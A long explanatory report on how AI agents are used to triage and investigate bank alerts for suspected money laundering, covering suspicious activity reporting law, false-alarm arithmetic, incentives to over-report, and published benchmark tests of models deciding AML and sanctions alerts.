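# Risks of AI agents that investigate bank customers for suspected financial crime

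## How a bank comes to report a customer, and which steps AI agents now take

Money laundering means disguising where the proceeds of a crime came from. Anti-money-laundering (AML) laws require banks, payment companies and similar firms to know who their customers are, watch their transactions and report activity that looks suspicious. Software at the bank flags unusual payments, and for decades employees reviewed those warnings by hand. Since about 2025, some firms have handed part of that work to AI agents. An agent here is a large language model that works through a case in several steps, calls tools such as database queries and web searches, and then recommends or makes a decision.

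Such an agent may treat an innocent customer as suspicious (a false alarm), who may then be secretly reported to the authorities or lose their account. It may dismiss a warning about someone who is laundering money (a miss). It may also include claims in a report that the evidence doesn't support. Whether anyone notices these errors depends mostly on which steps the agent handles and who reviews the case afterwards.

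### From the alert to the decision

In an invented example, a customer who owns a small grocery told her bank when she opened her account to expect about $3,000 in cash a week. One June, she deposits $8,600, $9,200, $7,900 and $9,500 in cash within three weeks. The bank does not know that the extra cash comes from a stall she has been running at a summer fair, or that she makes each deposit before her safe holds $10,000 because her insurance covers no more than that on the premises.

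Her bank runs transaction monitoring, which is software that scans payments and raises an alert when a rule or statistical model flags one. The FFIEC, the council through which US bank supervisors coordinate, publishes a manual for bank examiners. Its chapter *Suspicious Activity Reporting* gives cash activity between $7,000 and $10,000 as an example of what a filter might pick out. The range matters because banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, and some people split their cash into smaller deposits to avoid that report. This is called structuring, and it is a crime even if the money came from a legal source.

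The shop owner's deposits trigger an alert. No person has decided anything yet, and the bank has not told her anything. The FFIEC warns against drawing strong conclusions from an alert at this stage, since an inheritance or the sale of a house would also trigger one.

The first review of an alert is called triage. A first-line analyst normally looks at the alert, the customer's profile, recent transactions and any earlier alerts, then either closes the alert or escalates it for a full investigation. The shop owner's account looks suspicious because she has deposited almost four times the expected amount of cash, and every deposit was below the reporting threshold. The analyst escalates the alert, and the bank still hasn't told the shop owner about it.

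An investigator then goes through the bank's internal systems, follows its written procedure and writes a long account of what triggered the alert and what the evidence shows, according to American Banker's *Oracle launches agentic AI for tackling financial crime*. The investigator sees more than the analyst did, including the shop owner's older transactions, the people she pays and press coverage. The FFIEC notes that banks have no duty to confirm a crime, which is the work of law enforcement, so the investigator isn't trying to prove one. The investigator may ask the shop owner about the cash, as a bank may ask any customer about a deposit, but the federal reporting rule doesn't require the bank to ask, so the one fact that would clear her may never enter the file.

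The findings go to a compliance officer or a committee, who makes the final decision on whether to send the authorities a suspicious activity report (SAR). Whoever decides mostly sees what the investigator wrote. Many countries call the SAR a suspicious transaction report.

### Suspicion, secrecy and protection

The legal threshold for reporting is well below proof. Under the federal rule, reproduced in the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 (or several that add up to it) if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of three things. The first is that the money comes from crime, or that someone is moving it to hide its criminal origin. The second is that the transaction is designed to evade the reporting rules. The third is that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer,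 and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts.

The second and third of these could apply to the shop owner. In October 2025 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, issued guidance with the banking regulators that helps people in her position. Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that deposits at or near $10,000 do not by themselves require a report. According to America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements*, the bank has no duty to file unless it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that she meant to avoid the cash report. Account records rarely show intent, so two careful officers could read her four deposits differently. The FFIEC calls the decision "an inherently subjective judgment".

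If the officer decides to file, the bank has 30 calendar days to do so, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect. For urgent matters, such as ongoing laundering, it must also phone law enforcement immediately. The filing period starts when a proper review gives the bank reason to suspect a crime, not when the alert is raised, and the FFIEC asks only that the review take a reasonable time. How this applies to an agent is unclear. If an agent writes on Monday that the deposits are probably structuring, and a person first reads this three weeks later, an examiner could argue that the bank had reason to suspect on Monday.

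The report gives the shop owner's name, address, date of birth and social security number, and contains a narrative of who did what, when, where and how. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025), which describes an agent that drafts these reports, calls the narrative the most critical part and the most laborious to write. Nobody outside the bank and the authorities can correct it, because the report is secret. Neither the bank nor any employee may disclose a SAR or anything that would reveal that one exists, and a bank that receives a subpoena for one must refuse and notify FinCEN. Telling the customer is known as tipping off. The ban is meant to keep launderers from learning of a report and moving the money, but it also means that the shop owner has no chance to explain about the fair.

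The customer also cannot easily sue over the report. Federal law protects the bank and its staff from civil liability to anyone for making the report or keeping it confidential. According to the FFIEC, this protection also covers voluntary reports of activity below the reporting thresholds. The incentives favour filing, because an unnecessary report takes some staff time, whereas failing to file can break the law. Supervisors reduce this pressure a little, since examiners should not criticise a bank with a sound process for a single decision not to file, unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith.

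The bank decides separately whether to close the customer's account. A SAR does not oblige it to do so, and police sometimes ask a bank in writing to keep an account open. The bank applies its own standards, and the FFIEC expects it to have criteria for when repeated reports on a customer should lead to closure, with senior management and legal staff reviewing the case. These reviewers see her history of reports, but the letter telling her that the account will close can't say that there was a report. By its wording, the bank's legal protection covers the report and the silence about it, but not the closure.

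British and European law follow the same outline, but neither sets a minimum amount. In the United Kingdom, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 requires a report to the National Crime Agency as soon as practicable, and the Court of Appeal held in *R v Da Silva* (2006) that suspicion means thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility that the relevant facts exist. A British bank that fears a payment would make it a party to laundering must also ask the agency for consent and hold the payment meanwhile. The agency has seven working days to answer, and if it refuses, the hold continues for a further 31 days. A bank might therefore freeze a shop owner's money while its staff risk prosecution if they tell her why. In the EU, Directive 2015/849 requires banks to report promptly to the national financial intelligence unit and, as a rule, not to carry out the suspicious transaction until they have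 done so. A directly applicable regulation takes over most of these duties in July 2027. Both systems protect reports made in good faith, a condition that the American statute does not spell out.

### Rules, scores and agents

Banks now use three rather different technologies along this path, and people often call all of them AI.

Fixed rules are the oldest way to flag suspicious activity. Someone at the bank or its supplier writes down a condition, such as several cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000, and the software applies it to every account. The reason a rule flagged an account is easy to see, but criminals can also work out the rules. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) describes how launderers learned to keep deposits just below fixed thresholds.

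Statistical models give each transaction or customer a score. Some are trained on past cases that investigators labelled, and others measure how far a customer departs from her own history or from a peer group. A model that compares the grocer with other grocers might give her a low score because summer cash deposits are common among them, or a high score because her account is the most unusual in the group. Statistical models can combine many weak signals that no one would think to write into a rule, but explaining a score takes extra tools.

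Rules and scores mostly decide who gets an alert, and agents mostly come in afterwards. An ordinary text generator can summarise documents that an employee gives it or help draft a report, which are among the uses in McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime*. An agent also chooses what to look up next, reasons in text about what it finds and writes down the result. That result reads more like an explanation than the output of a rule or a score does, but because it is generated text, someone has to test whether the stated reasons match what drove the recommendation.

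AI agents are also starting to propose changes to the monitoring rules that raise alerts. Unit21's *How AI Agents for Financial Crime Run the Full Compliance Lifecycle*, a vendor's description of its product, covers a second kind of agent that studies completed investigations, including those the agents closed themselves, and suggests changes such as a higher threshold. If an investigation agent keeps closing one kind of real laundering as harmless, the second agent could recommend that the bank stop raising those alerts. Unit21's customers can first test a proposed rule on historical data, but the test only helps if that data is labelled correctly.

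AI agents appeal to banks because every alert needs a review and a written reason, including the many that are false alarms. Baran Ozkan, chief executive of the compliance software firm Flagright, put the cost of clearing one false alarm at $10 to $30 in PYMNTS's *AI Moves Compliance From Detection to Investigation* (2026). His firm sells software to address this problem, so the figure is best treated as an order of magnitude. The consultancy EY lists backlogs and skilled staff stuck on repetitive work among the motives. Large suppliers have responded to the demand. FIS (2026), which sells software to banks, announced in May that it was building an AML agent with Anthropic, with BMO and Amalgamated Bank involved in the development.

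### What an agent does with the alert

OnePay, an American consumer finance company, has published an unusually clear account of its agent. An alert starts the investigation with no human involved. The agent first loads the company's compliance procedures and collects the customer's profile, risk scores and full transaction history. It then compares the customer's behaviour with known laundering patterns and the company's risk thresholds, without retrieving more data. Next it searches the open web, and finally it writes a structured report with a recommendation. The system logs the data the agent retrieved and the reasoning it produced.

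OnePay prescribes this order because it found that the agent skipped data sources or jumped to conclusions when given looser instructions. Unit21's agents instead run separate tasks in parallel. For example, one task checks for structuring while another looks for people who share a phone number with the customer. A final prompt then merges the outputs into a draft.

Each step could help clear the shop owner or make her look more suspicious. The agent retrieves her profile, which still shows the $3,000 a week expected when she opened the account. Nie and colleagues point out that banks have rarely kept such profiles up to date. The agent queries her transactions and finds the four deposits and, if the query covers it, the payment to the fair's organisers. It searches for adverse news (press reports linking a person to crime) and may find a convicted fraudster with the same name. RegTech Analyst's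 *How AI agents are cutting costs in AML operations* promotes agents that can run a full investigation from as little as a name. This is convenient for the bank but may not be good for people with common names.

The agent then applies the bank's policy. When OnePay's agent misapplied a policy, the cause was almost always an ambiguity in the policy. A human analyst uses local knowledge to interpret an instruction such as "Escalate cash activity inconsistent with the business". An agent interprets it using whatever is in the file, and can easily treat a missing explanation as evidence of guilt. The grocer's deposits, for example, have a clear rationale that isn't in the data. In a sample exchange in EY's paper, the software reports regular dealings with people in several countries "without clear rationale".

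The agent then recommends closing or escalating the case and drafts the text. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) proposes a format that would help with missing facts. The model must cite a source for each claim and list separately what supports suspicion, what contradicts it and what is missing. A further check changes one plausible detail of the case and tests whether the recommendation and its reasons change sensibly. For the grocer, this check could add the stall permit to the file and test whether the word "structuring" disappears from the draft.

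### How much the agent decides alone

The least autonomous agents gather information and draft text, and a person decides. NICE Actimize's *A Step by Step Look at How Agentic AI Increases AML Investigation* (2026) describes agents that collect the data, plan the inquiry and summarise, while a human analyst completes the investigation and settles the case. First National Bank of Omaha uses agents to research alerts, according to *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026). Its supplier, Verafin, says the agents gather information for sanctions alerts (possible matches with official lists of people whom banks may not serve) and for reviews of higher-risk customers. The errors that analysts miss in this arrangement are mostly omissions, because they can check a sentence in the summary against the ledger, but the summary gives them nothing to check about a record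 the agent never opened. Drafting can also make the case one-sided. On EY's sample screen, the investigator first types that they want to file a report because the transactions match a laundering pattern, and the software then writes the case narrative. A narrative written to support a conclusion already chosen is unlikely to mention an innocent explanation for the transactions.

OnePay's agent also recommends an outcome, and a human analyst makes every final decision. A mistake at this grade still gets through whenever the analyst reads the recommendation but not the evidence behind it. The grocer can then be wrongly reported, or a real launderer cleared.

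Some agents close alerts without human review. Taktile, another vendor, advertises agents that do this for low-risk false alarms, and Unit21 offers the same as a setting that customers must switch on separately for each agent and each queue of alerts. If an agent wrongly closes an alert, the launderer has no reason to complain, and the bank learns of the mistake only if someone samples the closed cases or the police call. Taktile and Unit21 both promise a full audit trail, which is more than the law requires. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* explains that, under the October 2025 guidance, firms need not document a decision not to file. KPMG's *Scaling agentic AI in financial compliance* claims that regulators won't accept AI as the final actor on a case. This seems to conflict with letting agents close alerts, since closing an alert is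 the final decision on it. Either KPMG has only larger decisions in mind, or some vendors offer more autonomy than supervisors will tolerate.

A bank could also let an agent escalate a case without human review. The agents that RegTech Analyst describes judge whether a matter warrants escalation, but a member of staff does the final review. Without that review, a false alarm gets past triage before anyone has looked at it. An investigator will still see the grocer's case, which limits the danger if the investigator starts afresh. But the grocer's file now arrives with a written argument against her and a history of escalation, which will come up again with the next alert on her account.

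A bank can combine these grades, for example by letting the agent close alerts alone while people review everything it escalates. This combination deserves particular suspicion because reviewers then look only for false alarms, not for suspicious cases the agent wrongly closed. They would see fewer weak cases and conclude that the agent works well, even if it had become too quick to close alerts.

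## False alarms in arithmetic and in official counts

Launderers are rare among bank customers, so even a careful search turns up mostly innocent people. An agent that triages alerts can clear many of these people. The number it wrongly sends to an investigator depends as much on the alerts it receives as on its accuracy.

### A bank with a million customers

A hypothetical bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 launder money. Its transaction monitoring raises alerts on 600 of the launderers and on 1% of the innocent customers, which is 9,990 people. Only 5.7% of the customers with an alert are launderers, a share known as the monitoring's precision. Its recall, the share of launderers it flags, is 60%.

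The bank gives these alerts to an agent that correctly classifies 90% of the launderers and 90% of the innocent customers (a round number for the example, not a measured rate). The agent escalates 540 launderers and 999 innocent customers, so 35% of the people an investigator sees are launderers, compared with about 6% without the agent. The agent also closes the alerts on the other 60 launderers.

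The agent makes triage cheap, which gives the bank a reason to loosen its monitoring rules. Suppose looser rules flag 800 launderers and 5% of the innocent customers (49,950 people). That is about 40,000 more alerts than before. Flagright's chief executive put the cost of clearing a false alarm at $10 to $30, so human analysts would have cost the bank up to $1.2 million for the extra alerts. The bank might well have kept the strict rules to avoid that expense, but with the agent it adopts the looser ones.

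| | Strict rules | Loose rules |
|---|---|---|
| Launderers with an alert | 600 | 800 |
| Innocent customers with an alert | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| Launderers' share of alerts | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| Launderers the agent escalates | 540 | 720 |
| Innocent customers the agent escalates | 999 | 4,995 |
| Launderers' share of escalations | 35% | 12.6% |
| Launderers whose alerts the agent closes | 60 | 80 |

Under the loose rules, the bank finds 180 more launderers but investigates five times as many innocent people, or about 22 more for each extra launderer. A bank could defend that trade-off if the launderers are dangerous and the investigations are quick and discreet. But it may not notice the trade-off, because the agent is right about 90% of alerts under both sets of rules, so a test of the agent alone would show no change. To keep the number of innocent people investigated at 999 under the loose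 rules, the agent would have to clear 98% of the innocent customers flagged.

The agent lets through 90% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent, which multiplies the odds that an alert concerns a launderer by nine, whatever they were beforehand. Under the strict rules, this takes the ratio from one launderer for every 17 innocent customers to about one for every two, and under the loose rules from one for every 62 to about one for every seven.

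The example depends on guesses about the share of customers who launder money and the agent's accuracy under looser rules. Nobody knows the real share. If it were one in 10,000, with everything else as under the strict rules, only 5% of the customers the agent escalated would be launderers. Looser rules pick up people who look only slightly odd, so the agent might be right about more than 90% of the extra innocent customers. But the extra launderers would also look only slightly odd, so it might close more of their alerts.

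### What a 95% false positive rate means

People who work on money laundering often quote a "false positive rate" of 95%. They usually mean that 95% of alerts are false, not that banks flag 95% of innocent customers. In statistics, the false positive rate is the share of innocent people who get flagged, and the share of flags that are wrong is called the false discovery rate. At the invented bank with strict rules, the false discovery rate is 94% and the false positive rate is 1%.

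The confusion matters when a supplier advertises an improvement. The agent in the example closes 90% of false alerts under either set of rules, so its supplier could truthfully promise a bank a 90% cut in false positives even if the bank was about to investigate five times as many innocent people.

A 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an advocacy group for large American banks, suggests a false-alarm rate close to 95%. The participants reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), according to American Action Forum's *Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*. That is about four reports for every hundred alerts, so around 96% of alerts seem not to have led to a report.

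The figure is a reasonable rough description of the workload at large banks in one year, but a much weaker measure of how many flagged customers were innocent. One report can cover several alerts, and if the average report drew on three, then 12% of alerts contributed to a report. The banks surely reported some innocent customers and must have closed some alerts that concerned launderers. The institute also had an interest in showing that the rules create wasted work. Smaller banks, payment firms and newer monitoring systems may have quite different rates.

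### How many reports banks file and what becomes of them

Governments publish counts of suspicious activity reports (SARs), but not of alerts, which stay inside the banks. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives 4.8 million SARs for the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) cites a FinCEN total of 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, up 8% from 2024. The two periods overlap by nine months, so the choice of year is unlikely to explain a gap of 700,000. The growth rates also differ, as the fiscal-year count grew by only about 2% in its last year. Researchers looking for an effect of AI agents in these numbers would at least need to use the same series throughout.

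The number of suspicious activity reports in Britain has hardly changed. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* list 866,616 for the year to March 2025, more than four fifths of them from banks. The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* gives about 872,000 for the year before and a peak of roughly 901,000 in 2021–22.

TaxLive's *Europol report on anti-money laundering framework* summarises a 2017 study by Europol, the EU's police agency. EU countries recorded almost 1 million reports in 2014, over 65% of them from the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. This concentration probably reflects national reporting rules more than where launderers operate. Authorities investigated only around 10% of reports further, a share that had barely changed since 2006.

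The 10% measures what authorities did with the reports, which depends on both how good the reports were and how many people were available to read them, so it doesn't imply a false alarm rate of 90%. An understaffed agency leaves good leads unread, and a report that nobody follows up this year may identify a suspect later.

FinCEN's evidence that its data is used looks much stronger. Officials and investigators searched the data 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025. In 88.6% of the cases that Internal Revenue Service (IRS) criminal investigators opened, the main subject had at least one filing on record, counting cash reports as well as SARs. About 1,400 users answered a satisfaction survey, and 91% of the respondents who query the data found it valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness.

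But the IRS figure is the share of investigations that involved a filing. To judge whether reporting one more customer is worthwhile, a bank would need the share of reports that helped an investigation, which can be tiny even when the IRS figure is large. FinCEN's table for the FBI gives a crude estimate of roughly 0.4%, since it lists about 20,000 of that year's SARs as being on the subjects of investigations in five case programmes. The share of useful reports must be higher, because hundreds of other agencies have access and old reports can become relevant later. However, some of the 20,000 SARs were prompted by the investigations themselves, because a bank that receives a subpoena about a customer may review the account and file a report.

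British authorities froze a record £383 million in the year to March 2025, which The Paypers attributes partly to banks' requests for consent to a payment. The National Crime Agency received about 57,700 of these requests, around 7% of all suspicious activity reports. The frozen money is good evidence that these requests are valuable, but almost no evidence about the value of the other 93% of reports.

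Under American law, the reports should have a "high degree of usefulness". The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* complains that very little is known about which reports meet that standard. The institute is an interested party, but the official figures provide little of that information.

### Why banks may report too much

Banks might keep filing reports of doubtful value because not filing is riskier. The economist Előd Takáts modeled this idea formally in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006). He was motivated partly by a false report of money laundering about Bob Dole, the former US presidential candidate.

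In the model, a bank can pay to examine a transaction, which gives an alarming or a reassuring signal that may be wrong. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also has a cost. The authorities see whether the bank filed a report, but not how strong its suspicion was, and decide how hard to investigate. They fine the bank if they uncover laundering it failed to report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

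Even after a reassuring signal, a small chance of laundering remains. The bank will file a report anyway if

q × I × F > c

where q is the chance that the transaction is laundering despite the reassuring signal, I is the chance that the authorities uncover it without a report, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing. If the fine is very low, the bank doesn't bother to examine anything. At a moderate level, it examines transactions and reports the alarming ones. If the fine is too high, it reports everything, and the authorities learn no more than they would from a bank that reported nothing. Prosecutions first rise with the fine and then fall back to where they started.

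Suppose the invented bank keeps the strict rules and reports everyone the agent escalates. The agent closes alerts on 9,051 customers, of whom 60 (0.66%) are launderers. If the authorities uncover one in ten of the launderers the bank did not report, and fine it $400,000 each time, closing an alert costs the bank about $265 on average. Takáts cites a FinCEN estimate that a SAR takes a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours. If a report costs $300, closing the alert is cheaper for the bank, but if the agent brings that cost below about $265, reporting the customer becomes cheaper.

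Now an agent drafts the reports, and the cost of each falls to $30. Filing then costs the bank less than not filing for every one of the 9,051 alerts. The authorities receive 10,590 reports instead of 1,539, and the share that concern launderers falls from 35% to 5.7%, the same as before any triage. The extra reports cover 60 more launderers, but the authorities can't tell which of the reported customers the bank actually suspected.

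In 2006, Takáts warned that new technology would probably make reporting cheaper and could cause over-reporting. He suggested lowering fines and charging a fee for each report. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole. In the example, the fine would have to fall to about $45,000 before the bank went back to closing weak cases.

A more accurate agent has the opposite effect. If it escalated 99% of launderers instead of 90%, only 6 would remain among the closed alerts. The average cost of closing an alert would fall to about $27, slightly less than the $30 for a report, so the bank would go back to closing them. In this model, the number of reports depends on whether agents' accuracy improves as fast as the cost of writing reports falls.

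### How well the model fits

The model's assumption that banks have little to lose from a false report is right, given their legal protection and the secrecy around SARs. The cost of filing plausibly matters too. GAO, the US Government Accountability Office, found that reporting suspicious and other activity made up an average of 28% of compliance costs at 11 banks in 2018. The sample is small, and the figure includes routine reports on large cash transactions, but banks would like to cut this cost.

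The assumption about fines is less realistic. Supervisors mostly punish banks for weak systems, not for single missed reports. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties, and its list for the year names only three cases. When penalties are so rare and so large, a bank can't calculate the expected fine for a missed report, and fear may lead it to file more reports than any calculation would justify. Banks may soon have less to fear. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a rule proposed in April under which it would generally take enforcement action against a bank with a properly established programme only for significant or systemic failures. Lower expected fines should lead to fewer defensive reports, if compliance officers trust FinCEN to follow the rule. FinCEN would also consider whether the bank uses innovative tools such as AI effectively when deciding whether to act,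 so the same rule could encourage banks to adopt agents.

The weakest assumption is that the authorities cannot see how strong a suspicion is. A real SAR contains a narrative, and Italian banks grade each report for risk from 1 to 5. Dilution also does much less harm when an investigator searches a database for a suspect's name, and gets only the reports on that person, than when people read new reports in search of new cases. Adams and Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* describes IRS teams in large districts that download thousands of SARs a month and have to sort them quickly. It quotes one of the agency's supervisors as saying, "If everything is important, then nothing is important". Agents could make this sorting harder. The three hours a person had to spend on a report suggested that someone took the case seriously, but an agent can write a long narrative at almost no cost, so the narrative's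 length would not suggest this.

The evidence from real banks is mixed. Takáts compared American fines, reports and prosecutions from the mid-1990s on. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and reports multiplied, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. This pattern fits his model, but it consists of only eight or nine yearly figures, from a period when the September 2001 attacks changed what American investigators worked on.

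Two groups of researchers later tested the idea in Italy and came to different conclusions. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) follows 736 banks through 2012 and 2013 and compares those that supervisors inspected with similar banks that were not inspected. After an inspection, a bank filed about 18% more reports. Italy's financial intelligence unit rates each report for risk, and the increase included both high-rated and low-rated reports. *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024) adds data on what investigators did with the reports and again finds that the increase was not concentrated among the poor ones.

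This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which pressure from supervisors only produces noise. It doesn't refute the model, which predicts harm only when the pressure is excessive, and most Italian banks were probably under much less pressure than that. Supervisors also didn't choose which banks to inspect at random, and an inspection may teach a bank to recognise laundering as well as frighten it. In the raw averages for inspected banks, reports with high ratings rose by about 60% after the visit, while those with low ratings more than doubled and so became a somewhat larger share of the total.

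dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, studied Italian provinces from 2009 to 2012, after a reform that asked banks to use more judgement and was meant to reduce useless reports. They conclude that banks demanded less evidence before they filed, so that false reports probably increased and misses probably fell. This finding is less secure than the one on inspections. The researchers had no direct measure of how much evidence banks demanded, so they built one from the number of reports relative to local crime. They then found that it moved with the number of reports, which it would tend to do in any case. For misses they had no data at all and relied on their own theoretical model.

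None of this research covers AI agents. Thomson Reuters' *AI-driven SARs* predicts that they will cause a surge in reports, and Takáts's reasoning makes that believable. The official counts can't confirm it yet. American reports were already increasing before agents arrived, British ones fell slightly, and none of the published totals separates agent-drafted reports from the rest.

### Nobody has the right answers

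Unlike the reader of the invented example, a real bank never knows which of its customers are launderers. A SAR records a suspicion, and most never lead to a trial that would settle the matter. A closed alert shows only that one analyst, with limited time and an incomplete file, saw no reason to continue. Launderers who never trigger an alert don't appear in the records. Nobody can therefore calculate a monitoring system's true recall, and every published precision figure depends on someone's definition of a correct alert.

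The authorities could fill part of this gap by telling banks which reports were useful, but they rarely do. In *After FinCEN leak, banks want more help from regulators*, compliance officers say that they file thousands of reports a year and hear little back, and one describes "a bit of a black hole". According to FinCEN's April proposal, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), Congress meant a law passed in 2021 to bring more routine feedback between banks, regulators and law enforcement. That feedback would still cover only the customers whom the bank reported, not those it cleared.

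The Italian risk ratings are one of the better substitutes, because they come from trained analysts who can compare reports from many banks. They also suggest how far off a bank's own view can be. In 2012 and 2013, the banks graded about 65% of their reports as high-risk, while the intelligence unit gave a high rating to about 50%. But the unit's ratings are still opinions, and it doesn't rate alerts that the bank closed.

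All this makes it hard to tell how good an agent is. If a bank runs an agent on old alerts and compares its answers with what human analysts decided at the time, an agent that copies all the analysts' decisions, including the mistakes, will score 100%. A perfect agent will score lower if the analysts made any mistakes. Suppose the analysts at the invented bank had been right about 90% of launderers and 90% of innocent customers, and the bank now tests a perfect agent on the same 10,590 alerts. The agent escalates only the 600 launderers, so it agrees with just 90% of the old decisions. The bank's scoring counts 60 launderers whom the analysts had let go as false alarms, and 999 innocent customers whom they had escalated as misses.

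## Controlled tests of agents that decide alerts

When a bank compares an agent's decisions with its own past decisions, it mostly learns how closely the agent matches its analysts. In a controlled test, the testers settle the right answer to each case before running the agent. Vendors and researchers published several such tests in 2026, and their results appear to conflict. In one, the best model failed most of its cases, while in another a small model cleared almost every innocent customer. Much of the difference comes from what each test counts as an error.

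### Right decisions and adequate records

L1 AML Bench, a test by the company Bretton AI, measures how well models triage alerts. Bretton gave 79 cases to 14 models, and the best one, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43% of them, as Randall reported in *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (2026). To pass a case, a model had to decide correctly whether to escalate it and produce an accurate, defensible record of the investigation.

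The models made the same decision as human analysts 65% of the time, but only 28% of attempts also met the standard for the record. More than half of the attempts that matched the analysts' decision failed on the write-up. This matters to a bank because an examiner will later read the record, but it often matters less to the customer. If an agent correctly closes the grocer's alert but writes a muddled note, the attempt fails the test, though she never hears about it. A muddled note on an escalated case is worse because the investigator starts from it.

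For customers, the 35% of decisions that differed from the analysts' are more informative than the pass rate. How bad 35% is depends on the mix of cases. At a bank where 95% of alerts are false, a program that closed every alert unread would be right 95% of the time but never catch a launderer. The 79 cases presumably include a larger share that need escalating, but Randall's article doesn't give the figure. Without it, another finding is hard to interpret. Eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they wrongly flagged harmless activity. This could mean that they tend to overlook launderers, or only that most of the cases called for escalation, which gave the models more chances to miss.

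For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of the wrong decisions were errors of judgment, in which the model had the facts but drew the wrong conclusion. Giving such an agent access to more databases would therefore not fix most of its mistakes. Larger cases were also harder. The average pass rate was 13% in cases with ten or more counterparties (the people and firms on the other side of the customer's payments).

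All 14 models failed the same 24 of the 79 cases. These may be the hardest cases, but the analysts who supplied the answer key could also have been wrong, or the standard for the record could have been unreasonable, so someone should check the key. The ranking of the models means little. Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the leader with scores between 40% and 33%, and in a test with only 79 cases, the choice of cases could move a score by about ten points.

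Bretton also has a stake in the result. Its *AI-native financial crime operations* offers banks investigations by AI agents working with experienced human investigators, and low scores for general-purpose models make that combination look necessary. But a company that sells AI agents has little reason to exaggerate how bad AI in general is at the job, so the decision figures are fairly credible. The headline pass rate deserves more caution because it depends on how strict a standard Bretton chose for the record.

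O'Donoghue, in *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong*, describes a similar result from Cove Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models. Cove Labs gave models from four leading providers 110 fraud scenarios written by experts, and even the best model got one in three risk ratings wrong. This is close to Bretton's 35%, but probably by coincidence, since rating a scenario is a different task from deciding an alert. The one-in-three figure combines ratings that were too high, which would hurt innocent customers, with ratings that were too low.

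Neither result shows whether an agent is better than the older technology it works alongside. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) compares an agent with a statistical fraud score on 60 cases, half of them fraudulent. Flagging every case that scored at least 0.5 gave the right answer in 43 cases, and the agent was right in 39. In the eight cases where they disagreed, the agent corrected two of the score's errors and overturned six correct answers. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that the agent did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. The researchers also tested sending a case to a human whenever the agent contradicted a confident score. This rule caught two of the agent's 21 errors and sent no correct decisions for review, but they chose it after seeing the results. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* also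 describes the main benefit of language models as support for the person deciding, more than better classification.

### A sanctions test with known answers

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) used 12,200 synthetic customers, so Huyut knew who each one was. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and statistical tests before giving any model the study data.

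The customers included 1,200 people from the British and EU sanctions lists, with their details altered as they might be in a Turkish bank's records. For example, Abd al-Rahman could become Abdurrahman, or a middle name could disappear. Half of these people also had a small error in their date of birth, such as a swapped day and month. The other 11,000 customers were innocent. Some shared a listed person's name but not the date of birth, and others shared the date of birth but had a different, similar-looking surname.

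Conventional matching software compared the customers with the lists and raised alerts. Three open-weight models, which a bank can download and run on its own computers, then decided each alert under a 291-word policy. They could close an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was not the listed person, meaning either a date of birth that conflicted with every listed date or a truly different name. Spelling variants and small slips in the date did not count. Huyut compared the models with a fixed rule that applied the policy's date test exactly. The rule couldn't judge names, so it escalated every customer whose date of birth did not conflict.

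| | Innocent customers escalated per 1,000 screened | Listed people missed (of 1,117 with an alert) | Listed people missed without the faulty cases (of 1,097) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 24.4 | 20 | 0 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 16.9 | 21 | 21 |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 7.0 | 25 | 24 |
| gemma-4-31b | 0.6 | 17 | 17 |

Of the 1,653 innocent customers with an alert, the rule escalated 298 and gemma only 7. The rule had to escalate everyone who shared a date of birth with a listed person and had a similar surname, whereas a model could distinguish between similar surnames. Gemma also missed the fewest listed people of the three models.

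The comparison with the rule is less reassuring. The three models missed between 1.5% and 2.2% of the listed people, and all passed the safety test Huyut had set in advance, which required a miss rate clearly less than two percentage points above the rule's. But the rule itself missed 20 listed people when it should have missed none, since no listed person was supposed to have a conflicting date of birth.

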